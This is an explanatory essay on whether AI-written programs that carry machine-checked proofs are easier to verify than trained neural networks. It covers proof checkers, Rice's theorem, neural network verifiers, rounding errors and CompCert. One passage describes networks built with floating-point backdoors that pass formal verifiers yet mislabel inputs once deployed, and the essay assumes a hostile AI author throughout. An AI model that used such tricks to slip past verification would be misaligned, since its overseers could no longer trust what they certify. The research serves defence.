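# Would AI-designed successors built as explicit programs be easier to verify than neural networks?

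## What is proposed, and what does it mean to verify a program?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a stated requirement on every input in a given range. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers and operating system kernels, mostly where a fault would be very expensive. The most capable AI systems, by contrast, are trained neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which a procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusted until the outputs fitted the training data. Nobody wrote down the steps that such a network carries out, which makes it hard to prove much about them.

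Some researchers propose keeping the trained network in the laboratory and deploying a program it writes instead. The network would work out how to do something, write the method down as an explicit program (source code made up of instructions, like the code a human programmer writes), and add a proof that the program meets a stated requirement. A small, separate piece of software would check the proof, and the program would go into use only if the proof passed. The program would be the network's successor, a word that covers any AI system that an earlier AI system designed, wrote or trained.

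*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is the main statement of the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro split the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code meets it. People write the specification with AI assistance, and AI does the other three tasks, so it may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". The result is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that can run only such code, starting with the most dangerous installations: nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run advanced AI. They expect that powerful deployed systems of this sort "will generally not be neural networks", because the insides of language models look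 too messy for easy formal verification. They acknowledge that this expectation is controversial.

They prefer proof to better training because they have an adversary in mind. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood, so a valid proof is equally trustworthy whether a well-meaning system or a hostile one wrote it. In his later talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the central step vericoding, in which a person supplies a formal specification and an AI returns a program and a proof that the program meets it.

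A looser version from 2024, called constructability, omits the proof. Language models build a "plainly coded" system and change it through small edits, which people and other models review as a software team reviews contributions to a shared codebase. Confidence in the system comes from reading and testing the code.

The idea also has some support outside these circles. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, includes "verifiable program synthesis" among the routes to AI systems with guarantees. The idea has a practical motivation too. Ammann (2026), setting out a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, observes that AI agents can now write more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, while the ability to check that code has not kept up.

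### Specification, proof and checker

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines formal verification as mathematically proving that a formal model of a program P running in an environment E satisfies a formal property φ. P, E and φ each involve work that this definition doesn't describe.

The property φ is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. It can be narrow ("this program never divides by zero") or define the program's whole behaviour. The proof is about a mathematical model of P, so someone must first define exactly what each construct of the programming language does. E covers what the program depends on but does not control, such as the processor, memory and sensors.

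A proof here is a finite list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof can take years of ingenuity, but a computer can check one routinely with a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant and programming language Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) a core of a few thousand lines that checks every step, with independent reimplementations in other languages as a cross-check. The proposal depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. People need not understand the network that wrote the program, or follow the proof, as long as they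 can trust a few thousand lines of human-written code.

A checker's guarantee is narrow, though. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, similarly warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

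Every proof therefore depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the hardware. For the seL4 kernel, *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware behaves as modelled, that some hand-written low-level code and the start-up code are correct, that the logic is consistent and that the checker worked correctly. The kernel's developers worry least about the logic and the checker. They advise anyone with doubts to look at the assumptions about hardware and low-level code, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

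### A controller in one line

Suppose a motor moves a robot arm. Let e be the measured difference between where the arm should be and where it is, and let u be the command to the motor, from −1 (full power backwards) to 1 (full power forwards). The program that turns e into u is

`u = min(max(e, -1), 1)`

The specification is that for every real number e, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The proof goes by cases.

- If e < −1, then max(e, −1) = −1, and min(−1, 1) = −1. So u = −1, which is within the bounds.
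- If −1 ≤ e ≤ 1, then max(e, −1) = e, and min(e, 1) = e. So u = e, which is within the bounds because e is.
- If e > 1, then max(e, −1) = e, and min(e, 1) = 1. So u = 1, which is within the bounds.

Every real number falls under one of these cases, so three lines are enough to prove that the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

A tester would instead run the program on sample values of e and check the results. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes its title from a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and describes an exception he allowed, which is that a tester can try every input when the set of inputs is finite. If the computer stores e in 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible values, and testing them all takes about four seconds at a billion tests a second. With 64 bits it takes nearly six centuries, though the proof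 stays the same length.

The deeper difference is that a verifier can learn what a program does by reading it. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, describes a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests can't distinguish them unless an input falls in that interval. This limits only verifiers that learn about a system by querying it, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on any verifier that has to finish in reasonable time. Someone with the source code can read the value of θ directly. The weights of a large network can be read too, but reading them settles little about how the network will behave.

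Interpretability research tries to change that by looking inside trained networks for patterns that represent concepts or carry out steps of a computation. Song and colleagues class the results as evidence of trustworthiness that comes from insight into why a system behaves as it does. If someone trained a small network to imitate the controller above, an interpretability researcher might find the parts that hold the output at its two limits and conclude that the network clamps its input. That explanation could well be correct, but it wouldn't guarantee the network's behavior for every input until someone turned it into a proof.

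The three cases do not rule out every failure. If the sensor sticks at 5, the program sends u = 1 and drives the arm at full power into whatever is in the way, while still meeting the specification. If the motor overheats above 0.8, then 1 was the wrong bound. Engineers separate two questions, which Song and colleagues phrase as "did I build the system right?" (verification) and "did I build the right system?" (validation). The proof covers only verification. This is why the developers of seL4 still test code that they have already verified. Some of those tests check the specification, to confirm that the kernel's interface is what its developers intended.

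The specification is also very weak. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and so does `u = -min(max(e, -1), 1)`, which pushes the arm away from its target. Requiring u to be the number between −1 and 1 nearest to e would exclude both programs and fully determine the behaviour, but this specification is hardly shorter than the program itself. De Moura takes advantage of this similarity by using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, where one exists. The AI's task is then to write a fast program and prove the two equivalent. This approach needs somebody who can write the slow program.

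The model of the machine can also be wrong in a subtler way. The proof is about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which include a special value called "not a number" that invalid calculations such as zero divided by zero produce. Every ordering comparison with that value is false. Given this input, Python evaluates the line above to "not a number", which breaks the specification. The standard C functions for minimum and maximum ignore the value and return −1, which meets the specification but runs the motor backwards at full power in response to a broken reading. The proof is valid in both cases, but its author assumed that e was a real number, and that assumption was part of the trusted base, which is not checked.

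The proof also doesn't depend on where e came from, so the bound would still hold if a trained network computed e. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) generalise this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They add a "judge" function after any model that is certain to stop. The function checks each output and replaces any that fails with a default that passes. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, but takes longer to run and loses some accuracy. They concede that in practice the main difficulty is writing the judge. This result is both useful and awkward for the proposal, because it means that proving something about a system's outputs does not always require the whole system to be an explicit program.

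### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that sceptics sometimes cite to argue that verifying programs is impossible. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which output a program gives for each input. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The controller's specification shows why. If a tool could decide, for any program, whether it ever returns a value outside the range from −1 to 1, we could use it to find out whether any program *a* stops on any input *i*. We would write a new program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns 2. If *a* stops, *t* returns 2, which is out of range. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns a value, so it never returns one out of range. We could therefore learn whether *a* stops on *i* by checking *t*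 with the tool. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, and press reports took it to mean that safe advanced AI is mathematically impossible. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER argues that Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs, doesn't rule out verifying the particular programs engineers care about, just as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answers that designers could build the machine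 not to do this, and that solving the problems people care about does not seem to require it. That seems right, but it turns an impossibility into a restriction on design, and how much designers would give up by accepting the restriction is a fair question.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can take any finished program and always return a correct yes or no. The proposal avoids this limit by requiring whoever supplies a program to supply a proof with it. A proof checker then only has to decide whether that proof is valid, and it always finishes. It cannot recognise a good program that comes without a proof, so the rule "run only what has passed the checker" will keep some safe programs out of use. Agarwal calls a verification method sound if it never certifies a bad system, complete if it never rejects a good one, and tractable if it finishes in reasonable time. Agarwal argues that no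 method has all three properties for AI systems in general, though a method can have any two. The proposal keeps soundness and tractability and gives up completeness.

Whether that is a small sacrifice depends on how the programs are written. Even short, readable code can be very hard to verify, which matters for any scheme that relies on people reading the code. For example, a three-line program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. A child can follow this program, but mathematicians have tried for more than eighty years to prove that it stops for every starting number, without success.

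An author who wants a proof can, however, write the program to make it easier to prove. For instance, if every loop has a fixed upper limit, the program obviously stops. Melo and colleagues make the point systematically. If every component in a finite set provably has a property, and the components can be combined only in ways that preserve it, then every resulting system has the property too. There are infinitely many such systems, and none has to be examined from scratch once it is built.

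The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory and so a finite number of states that someone could in principle check one by one. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this finiteness when they argue that proof is the only safe path. They argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But this inference allows proofs of any length, and a safe system's proof may well be too long for anyone to write down. One megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, whereas Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 as a size at which checking stays tractable. Agarwal notes that present language models also have finitely many states, because their context windows are fixed and their numerical precision is limited, so the obstacle to verifying them is the amount of computation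 required.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the most pessimistic reading of Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita holds that a truly general AI must be able to compute anything computable and to modify itself, and proves that no algorithm can always tell from a system's present certificate whether its next version will be safe. The argument still allows for verifying one fixed system at one moment, and for a rule that installs an update only when a checked proof comes with it. The paper counts proof-carrying code among the strategies that gain safety by giving something up, such as some of the changes the system could make to itself.

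### What the answer depends on

A successor written as a program would be easier to verify than a trained network only if three separate questions all have good answers. They do for the motor controller, but cases where one of the questions has no good answer are easy to find.

- Can anyone state the property? Tegmark and Omohundro set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as a requirement too complex to begin with, and suggest starting from such properties as the impossibility of entering a computer without valid credentials. They call that one quite easy to specify, which is optimistic, since the statement has to come with a model of every way in.
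- Can anyone prove that this system has it? The three-line program about halving and tripling had a perfectly clear specification for all the decades in which nobody could prove it.
- Can an explicit program do the job? Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket, but could not write down the method by which she recognises her own mother.

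## How far can trained networks be verified?

A very small neural network can do the motor controller's job. Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough for the controller:

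`u = relu(e + 1) - relu(e - 1) - 1`

If e is below −1, both ReLUs return 0 and u = −1. If e is between −1 and 1, only the first is active, and u = (e + 1) − 0 − 1 = e. If e is above 1, both are active, and u = (e + 1) − (e − 1) − 1 = 1. So three cases are again enough to prove that the network gives the same answer as `min(max(e, -1), 1)` for every real number e.

That was easy because whoever chose these weights knew where the cases divide. A verifier for a trained network has only the weights, often millions of them, and must find the cases itself.

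### Intervals and cases

The cheapest method pushes a range of values through the network. Suppose e lies between −3 and 3.

- e + 1 lies between −2 and 4, so the first ReLU returns something from 0 to 4.
- e − 1 lies between −4 and 2, so the second returns something from 0 to 2.
- u is therefore at least 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 and at most 4 − 0 − 1 = 3.

The result is true but too loose to prove that u stays between −1 and 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the principle behind such methods: the set computed at each step must contain every output the real network could produce, so if the enlarged set meets the specification, the network does too. If the enlarged set fails, the network may or may not meet the specification. Here u could reach 3 only if the first ReLU returned 4, which needs e = 3, while the second returned 0, which needs e ≤ 1. The intervals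 allow this impossible combination because they don't record that both ReLUs receive the same e.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations, and the network is a linear formula within each one. If both are inactive, u = −1. If only the first is active, u = e, and e lies between −1 and 1. If both are active, u = 1. The fourth combination is impossible because it requires both e ≤ −1 and e ≥ 1. The exact range of u is therefore −1 to 1.

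Trained networks are hard to verify because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases to check. Each of the 45 small networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 ReLUs, so it can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

### Reluplex and the worst case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which made verifying networks of that size tractable for the first time. Reluplex is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that searches for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. The user asks for a violation, such as an e between −3 and 3 for which u > 1, and any the solver finds is a counterexample. If it can rule out every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the property holds.

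Reluplex first solved the linear part of the problem, then repaired ReLUs whose inputs and outputs didn't match. It split a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs kept failing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

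Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved it quickly for every network could also be used to solve many notoriously hard problems quickly. The problem is this hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then `1 - relu(1 - x - y - z)` is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine such pieces to evaluate any logical formula, so checking whether its output can reach a certain value amounts to checking whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes the formula true.

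This limit applies to the worst case and, like Rice's theorem, doesn't rule out verifying particular systems. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Bounding with lines

The strongest current verifiers combine better bounds with selective splitting. Instead of using intervals, they enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry linear expressions in the original input through the network, as in the CROWN family of methods. The controller is small enough that one can do this calculation by hand.

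The first ReLU's input runs from −2 to 4. Over that range its graph never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so relu(e + 1) ≤ ⅔(e + 3). The second ReLU never falls below β(e − 1), for any slope β from 0 to 1. Together these give

u ≤ ⅔(e + 3) − β(e − 1) − 1.

With β = 0, the bound is 3, no better than with intervals. With β = ⅔, the terms in e cancel and the bound falls to 5/3. By a similar argument, u is at least −5/3. A version called α-CROWN chooses good slopes automatically by gradient ascent.

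The bound of 5/3 still doesn't prove the property, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If e ≤ −1, both ReLUs are inactive and u = −1. If e ≥ −1, the first ReLU is exactly e + 1, and the second has inputs from −2 to 2. Taking β = 1 gives u ≤ (e + 1) − (e − 1) − 1 = 1. The line bounding the second ReLU from above is now ½(e + 1), which gives u ≥ ½(e + 1) − 1 ≥ −1. This completes the proof without splitting on the second ReLU.

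This procedure, called branch and bound, can settle most of a large network's 2^n cases in groups, without checking each one. A graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP runs competing verifiers on the same problems at equal hardware cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 of them and finding counterexamples in the rest. Its results on six groups of problems show the range:

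| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability in a region of states | about 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label for a box around a sentence's rewordings | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on turn advice over ranges of flight conditions | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
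| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress since Reluplex is obvious. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem, and the winner often needed about two seconds.

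Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table without difficulty but failed in 77 out of 200 cases on transformers a thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs or other nonlinear parts the range of inputs leaves undecided. A small enough change to a picture leaves most ReLUs firmly on or off, so the verifier needn't split those. One group of problems uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The two leading tools still solved all 120 problems in that group, but most of the others did worse, so networks with identical behaviour can differ considerably in how easy they are to verify.

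Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier takes one picture and proves that the label stays the same for every picture within a small distance of it. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture could change by up to 1/255, one step of brightness. Even counting only whole steps, that allows more than 10^1,400 pictures, too many to test, and they would all look the same to a person. The proof doesn't establish that the label is correct, and each new picture needs its own proof.

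Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One, trained to withstand pixel changes of 8/255, labels 57.2% of test pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%. The verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5% of the test pictures for this classifier. Across six such classifiers, it failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

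The controller problems are closer to what an engineer would want because they cover whole regions of operation. For the quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, the property is Lyapunov stability, which means that a certain measure of distance from the target state must keep falling so that the aircraft settles. Only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved any of these cases. However, the quadrotor in the proof is a small network trained to approximate the real dynamics, so the result holds for the real aircraft only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

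These results depend on the verifiers being correct, and some verifiers aren't. α,β-CROWN gave a wrong answer on one problem from a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which descends from the SMT approach, had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples over the main track. Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months, had none. That is impressive, but passing these tests doesn't prove that Vibecheck is correct. A verifier that finds a counterexample can show it, but when it reports that a property holds, the competition does not yet require a proof that a small independent checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues list that as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on such a result must trust the verifier and its numerical libraries.

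### Why nobody can verify that a language model does not deceive

All of these properties consist of inequalities on the numbers that go into a network and the numbers that come out. "Does not deceive" has no such form. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on whether it is false or misleading, on what the model in some sense takes to be true, and on what the reader will conclude from it. Nobody has a formula for any of these in terms of a model's inputs, weights and outputs. (A program that held conversations would need the same missing formula.)

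For networks that process text, it is also unclear which inputs a useful property should cover. Local robustness makes sense for images because slightly changing the pixel values barely changes what one sees. Text has no equivalent, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of a thousand tokens.

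The sentence classifier in the table is the closest the competition comes to this. Some of its problems concern users asking a chatbot whether it is human, and others concern medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units assigns the label. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers, and asked whether every point in the box gets the right label. In 662 of 1,080 cases, at least one point didn't, although some of the mislabelled points may not correspond to any sentence. Where every point was proved to get the right label, the proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box. It also doesn't show that a chatbot that recognises the question will answer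 it honestly.

### Rounding can break a proof

The proof about the controller network assumed real-number arithmetic, but networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, often float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 2^24 = 16,777,216 and 2^25, float32 can represent only even numbers. Let e = 16,777,218, with the network evaluated from left to right.

- e + 1 = 16,777,219 is not representable, and the standard rounding rule turns it into 16,777,220.
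- e − 1 = 16,777,217 becomes 16,777,216.
- The difference is 4, and subtracting 1 leaves u = 3.

The network outputs a command for three times full motor power, even though the theorem about real numbers is still true. If the computer subtracts the 1 before it subtracts the second ReLU's output, the result is 4. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The min/max program returns 1 in all these cases because it only compares numbers and picks one, so it never rounds.

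No real sensor would report an error of 16 million, but violations begin at much smaller inputs. At the largest float32 number below 8, the network returns about 1.0000005. The excess is too small to affect a motor, but it makes the statement u ≤ 1 false. Between −3 and 3, rounding never pushes the output out of bounds, so a modest restriction on inputs is enough here. Explicit programs that do arithmetic have rounding errors too, but networks are more exposed to them because they add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

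Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit differences in floating-point arithmetic. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One of the two values scrambled the labels, so the network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. A second network's output depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed pictures in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

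Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including several from the CROWN family, on the altered networks. All ten caught the network that reacted to batch size, but they missed the one that reacted to precision and certified pictures that the deployed network would mislabel. They also missed a subtler order-based backdoor, although it didn't fire in any of the eight environments tested. These attacks were built deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. But the case for demanding proofs from AI systems rests on the possibility that the author is hostile, and a hostile author could build backdoors like these.

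The gap can be closed if the verifier knows exactly how the network will run. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes trustworthy when it follows the same fixed order, precision and rounding as the deployed system. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that float32 computes a sum exactly in any order if all the numbers are multiples of one common unit and their absolute values add up to at most 2^24 of those units. For the controller, this covers every whole number e from −8,388,607 to 8,388,607. The paper applies the condition to small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, mostly as small integers or short binary fractions. Gradient descent rarely produces such weights, and even with them, the low-precision modes common on AI chips break the condition.

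### Compact proofs

General-purpose verifiers work from a network's weights without an explanation of the algorithm those weights implement. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation, and a good one should make proofs shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a toy problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

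The networks use a simple method, which can be read from their weights. Each network has one attention head, a component that outputs a weighted blend of the input numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in the blend by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates and the network copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees.

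- The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.
- A second proof shows that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three distinct numbers. It needs about 2^25 operations and guarantees 95.3%.
- A third uses nearly the whole explanation and treats what remains as error. It needs about 2^21 operations and guarantees 70.2%. Without one algebraic trick for combining the errors, the figure drops to 34.9%.

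The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It is still a weaker kind of guarantee than the bound on the controller, because it doesn't identify the inputs on which the network might fail, and an adversary would look for those inputs.

The third proof shows the main obstacle. The explanation accounts for most of what the weights do, and the rest looks like noise. A proof has to assume that this noise does as much damage as possible. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

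Later work has not removed this obstacle. People had to write the early proofs by hand for each network and task, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate them. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. Suppose its description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most K. Then the description of the next layer is off by at most Kε, plus any new error that arises there. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, the first error can grow about a thousandfold. In experiments on a model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for single layers of a certain type, but none for the model as a whole.

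*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small circuit taken from a transformer makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program over a stated set of inputs. The paper states that verifying whole language models is outside its scope.

### Estimates in place of proofs

These bounds are too loose to be useful because they assume the worst case. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all push in the same direction, but usually to around 0.1 if they are independent. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for analysing the typical case, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has built its research programme on doing so.

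ARC wants to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Testing is a poor way to make this estimate, because a model might misbehave only in rare situations that the tests don't include. ARC's rule is never to assume that a model's unexamined behaviour resembles what has been examined.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, illustrates the rule with prime factors. The task is to estimate how many more of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds 60 with an even number and 40 with an odd number. Ordinary sampling would put the surplus at 20% of all the numbers. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the two kinds balance and that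 one number carries no information about another, so it would put the total surplus at just the 20 already found.

The programme's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for every network architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. ARC has such an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the controller. For networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, it calculates the mean, variance and further statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. It estimates the average output to a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

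Training puts structure into networks that breaks the presumption of independence. ARC hopes to detect this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice, but it does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It expects to need to watch the training itself, because cryptographic techniques could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its weights beyond what it does. Realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, remain largely unexplored. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes, which the post calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

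Even a successful estimator would not protect against adversaries in the way Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to. An adversary can make an assumption of independence false, and a network trained to hide something might also make it false without anyone intending that.

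## What did CompCert and seL4 prove, and what did it cost?

Explicit programs have been verified much more successfully than neural networks. CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, an operating-system kernel, both have machine-checked proofs that cover nearly everything they do. CompCert is also a commercial product, and Boeing has flown an autonomous helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. People wrote the proofs for both by hand, before AI could do much of the work, and kept unusually good records of the effort involved.

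### CompCert's theorem

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a program misbehave even if someone has proved its source code correct. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA therefore decided to prove a compiler correct. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) explains that with a verified compiler, safety properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled code.

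The name for what Leroy proved is semantic preservation. In outline, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) states it like this. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program T without reporting an error, and suppose S never does anything that the definition of C leaves undefined. Then, for every behaviour B,

if T can show B, then S can show B.

A program's behaviour here means its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it stops or runs forever. The implication goes only one way because C sometimes leaves the compiler a choice, such as which of two function calls to run first. The compiler may make that choice, but the compiled program T may not do anything that the source program S could not have done.

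CompCert translates in small steps called passes. The 2009 version had 14 of them and used eight intermediate languages along the way. One pass decides which variables go into which registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. There are usually more variables than registers, so some variables have to share. Here is a two-line program before and after that pass, starting with a = 5:

| Source line | Compiled line | Source variables afterwards | Register afterwards |
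|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (start) | a = 5 | r1 = 5 |
| `t = a + 1` | `r1 = r1 + 1` | a = 5, t = 6 | r1 = 6 |
| `u = t * 2` | `r1 = r1 * 2` | a = 5, t = 6, u = 12 | r1 = 12 |

To prove this correct, one shows that as the two programs run line by line, every variable that later code will read equals its register. This condition holds at the start, and each line preserves it. It can't cover every variable, because after the first line a is still 5 and no register holds 5, but this does no harm because nothing reads a again. If a third line did read a, the condition would require r1 to hold both 5 and 6 after the first line, and the proof would fail, as it should, because the compiled program would be wrong.

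This is a forward simulation. Whenever a source state matches a compiled state and the source program can move to a new state, the compiled program can take one or more steps to a state that matches the new one. Applying this repeatedly covers runs of any length, including infinite ones. Passes that delete instructions need an extra argument, because the compiled program may have no step to take when the source program moves. The proof must then define a whole number that decreases each time this happens, so that the compiled program can't stay in one state forever while the source program keeps running. The compiled program is also deterministic, so the run that the simulation constructs is the only one possible for the given inputs.

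If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. This lets a developer add an optimisation and prove only that one pass.

CompCert uses an unproved routine to choose which variables share registers, and a second routine, which Leroy proved correct, checks the result. Choosing well is a hard problem, and good methods for it rely on many heuristics. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* describes checking a register allocation as much easier than proving the allocator correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal has the same structure, with an untrusted AI in place of the unproved routine.

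The theorem has some important exclusions.

- **Undefined programs.** If the source program reads past the end of an array, the compiled program may do anything. Many security holes in C code begin in just this way.
- **Refusals.** A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem.
- **The two ends of the chain.** In 2009 the proof did not cover the parser and the code that simplified C before the verified passes, or the assembler and linker that came after them.
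- **Speed and memory.** The compiled program may be slow. It may also run out of stack space, because the model of memory has no limit.

### Csmith

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested whether any of this makes a difference in practice. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each program has a single correct result. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, at several levels of optimisation, and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which one.

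"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 new bugs found in three years of testing, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

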